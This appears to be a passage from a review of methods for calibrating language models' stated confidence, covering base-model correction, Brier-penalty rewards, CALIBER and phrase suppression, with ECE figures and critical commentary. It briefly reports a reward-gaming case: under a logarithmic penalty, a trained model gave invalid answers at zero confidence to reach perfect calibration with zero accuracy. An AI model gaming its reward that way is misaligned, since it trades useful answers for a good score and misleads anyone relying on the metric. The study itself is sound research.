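The method did about as well as correction using labels, partly because there were few labeled questions per subject. Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance, since each subject's test is small. On MedMCQA, a single large set of medical exam questions, the ECE of Llama 3 70B fell from 0.198 to 0.035. The results for models corrected this way are all unsigned, so they don't show whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence.

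The base model doesn't have to come from the same family as the model being calibrated. With Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070. Two less well calibrated base models gave slightly worse results, 0.078 and 0.080.

How much correction a model needs depends on its post-training. Luo and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA. ECE was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after further reinforcement learning. The correction brought all three to between 0.046 and 0.060. The higher ECE after DPO also supports the view that preference training adds to the harm supervised fine-tuning does to calibration.

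This method works only as well as the base model is calibrated. Base models that reason before answering are underconfident on mathematics, as measured by answer frequency, so copying their confidence in that setting could cause underconfidence.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training can target the confidence that a model states. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, an answer earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever confidence comes with it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. With c = 1 for a right answer, c = 0 for a wrong one, and stated confidence q, the reward is

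$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when q equals p and grows equally fast whether q is above or below p, so the penalty is the same for 20 points of overconfidence as for 20 points of underconfidence. Neither label smoothing nor the reward-model correction PPO-C has this symmetry. The first term rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

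This second property depends on the choice of penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19 on average when the model reports 50% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0. When Damani and colleagues used this penalty to train a model to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, the model gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and got 34.4% right. The logarithmic penalty didn't cause this failure on ordinary factual questions, so the risk depends on the task.

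The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the training questions were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so that uncertainty would often be warranted.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy, ECE | Average of six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
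| Trained for correctness and calibration | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness has an ECE equal to its error rate in both columns, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence in everything. The calibration charts confirm that almost all its answers fall in the top confidence band. This seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning improved calibration. The difference may come from how much the models reasoned, since the correctness-only model wrote only 92 tokens per answer on HotpotQA.

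The calibration reward removed nearly all of that overconfidence on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. It could easily have made the model underconfident, because the test questions came with all the necessary paragraphs, which made them easier than most of the training questions. With an ECE of 0.03, any net underconfidence was at most 3 points.

The model stayed overconfident on other question sets. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on the unfamiliar sets. On those sets, it was still lower than for the model trained only for correctness.

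The average over six datasets could also hide some underconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, all the models were right about 90% of the time, so the model that was always nearly certain looked well calibrated. A model that had learned to express less confidence would be most likely to become underconfident on a dataset like this. The researchers mention large differences between datasets but don't report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each one.

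The calibration reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to reflect did. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped its analysis. The reward helped Qwen3-8B less, reducing its ECE to 0.23, compared with 0.36 under the correctness-only reward.

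### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* extends this approach by having the model state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first figure is based only on the question, so its target is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. The second figure's target is whether that particular answer is right. If 20 of 32 attempts succeed, the first target is 62.5% for all 32, while the second is 100% for the 20 right answers and 0% for the 12 wrong ones. Training penalizes the squared difference between each confidence figure and its target, and still rewards right answers.

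The Cohere researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers (BigMathDigits). They report ECE and the mean confidence for right and wrong answers separately, but no signed gap. Weighting the two means by accuracy gives the figures below.

| Question set and model | Accuracy | Confidence before reasoning | Confidence after answering | Signed gap after answering | ECE |
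|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits, 7B | 78.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | −0.9 | 0.028 |
| BigMathDigits, 30B | 81.7% | 93.2% | 82.7% | +1.0 | 0.022 |
| GPQA, 7B | 38.2% | 51.7% | 43.0% | +4.8 | 0.093 |
| GPQA, 30B | 58.0% | 88.9% | 58.8% | +0.8 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 63.0% | 59.4% | 71.2% | +8.2 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 57.0% | 89.3% | 68.0% | +11.0 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 5.0% | 37.5% | 34.5% | +29.5 | 0.296 |
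| SimpleQA, 30B | 4.9% | 87.6% | 44.7% | +39.8 | 0.399 |

After answering, neither model was underconfident by more than a point on any set. On mathematics, both overconfidence and underconfidence were tiny, but the researchers used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report, so those two results look somewhat better than they should. On SimpleQA, the models were still badly overconfident. None of the four sets was very easy for these models, so the results don't show whether they would be underconfident on questions they nearly always get right.

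Training with Damani and colleagues' reward under the same conditions gave the 7B model an ECE of 0.092 on BigMathDigits and 0.546 on SimpleQA, so the second confidence score seems to help. Swapping the two targets raised ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets for both model sizes. On mathematics, the swapped version was slightly better for the 7B model but much worse for the 30B model.

The paper suggests that stating confidence before reasoning helps because the model learns to judge how solvable a question is. That doesn't fit the 30B model well. Its confidence before reasoning was around 90% on every set, including SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time. It adjusted its confidence for difficulty almost entirely after it had written an answer.

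A correction can work on one test and fail on another. One comparison method trained the 30B model to state its confidence only before reasoning. On BigMathDigits, the trained model's ECE was 0.023, almost the best result, but its AUROC was only 0.508. It had in effect learned its average accuracy on mathematics. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.756.

### Suppressing phrases in the reasoning

A simpler approach is to change the wording of the reasoning. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) had nine models reason about multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They used regression to find which sequences of one to five words were associated with high confidence, then told each model to avoid its top five.

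Calibration plots show that all nine models were overconfident before suppression. For afterward, the researchers report only unsigned measures, which don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. ECE fell in seven models, stayed the same in one and rose in Llama 3.3. These are four of the more informative cases.

| Model | Accuracy before, after | ECE before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 mini | 66.0%, 65.4% | 0.285, 0.128 |
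| Qwen3 | 75.9%, 82.6% | 0.198, 0.166 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 62.0%, 25.1% | 0.245, 0.079 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.2%, 28.2% | 0.121, 0.146 |

Phi-4 mini looks like the best result, because its ECE more than halved while its accuracy hardly moved. Its mean confidence must have ended up between 53% and 78%, so it could be anywhere from 13 points underconfident to 13 points overconfident. (Its Brier score also got worse.)

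Qwen3 improved because it became more accurate. Its ECE after suppression is close to its error rate of 17.4%, so it was probably still almost certain of every answer. R1-Distill-Llama's large drop in ECE isn't a success either, because it reflects low-confidence guessing. The model's accuracy fell to about chance, and its mean confidence can't have been above 33%. Both this model and Llama 3.3 performed worse after suppression, contrary to Ozaki and colleagues' claim that suppression works without a loss of performance.

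They also did the opposite and told the models to use the phrases. If the phrases cause overconfidence, this should have made calibration worse, but ECE fell in five of the nine models. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding any new instruction about wording. The same phrase also went with higher confidence in some models and lower confidence in others, so developers couldn't reuse one model's list for another.
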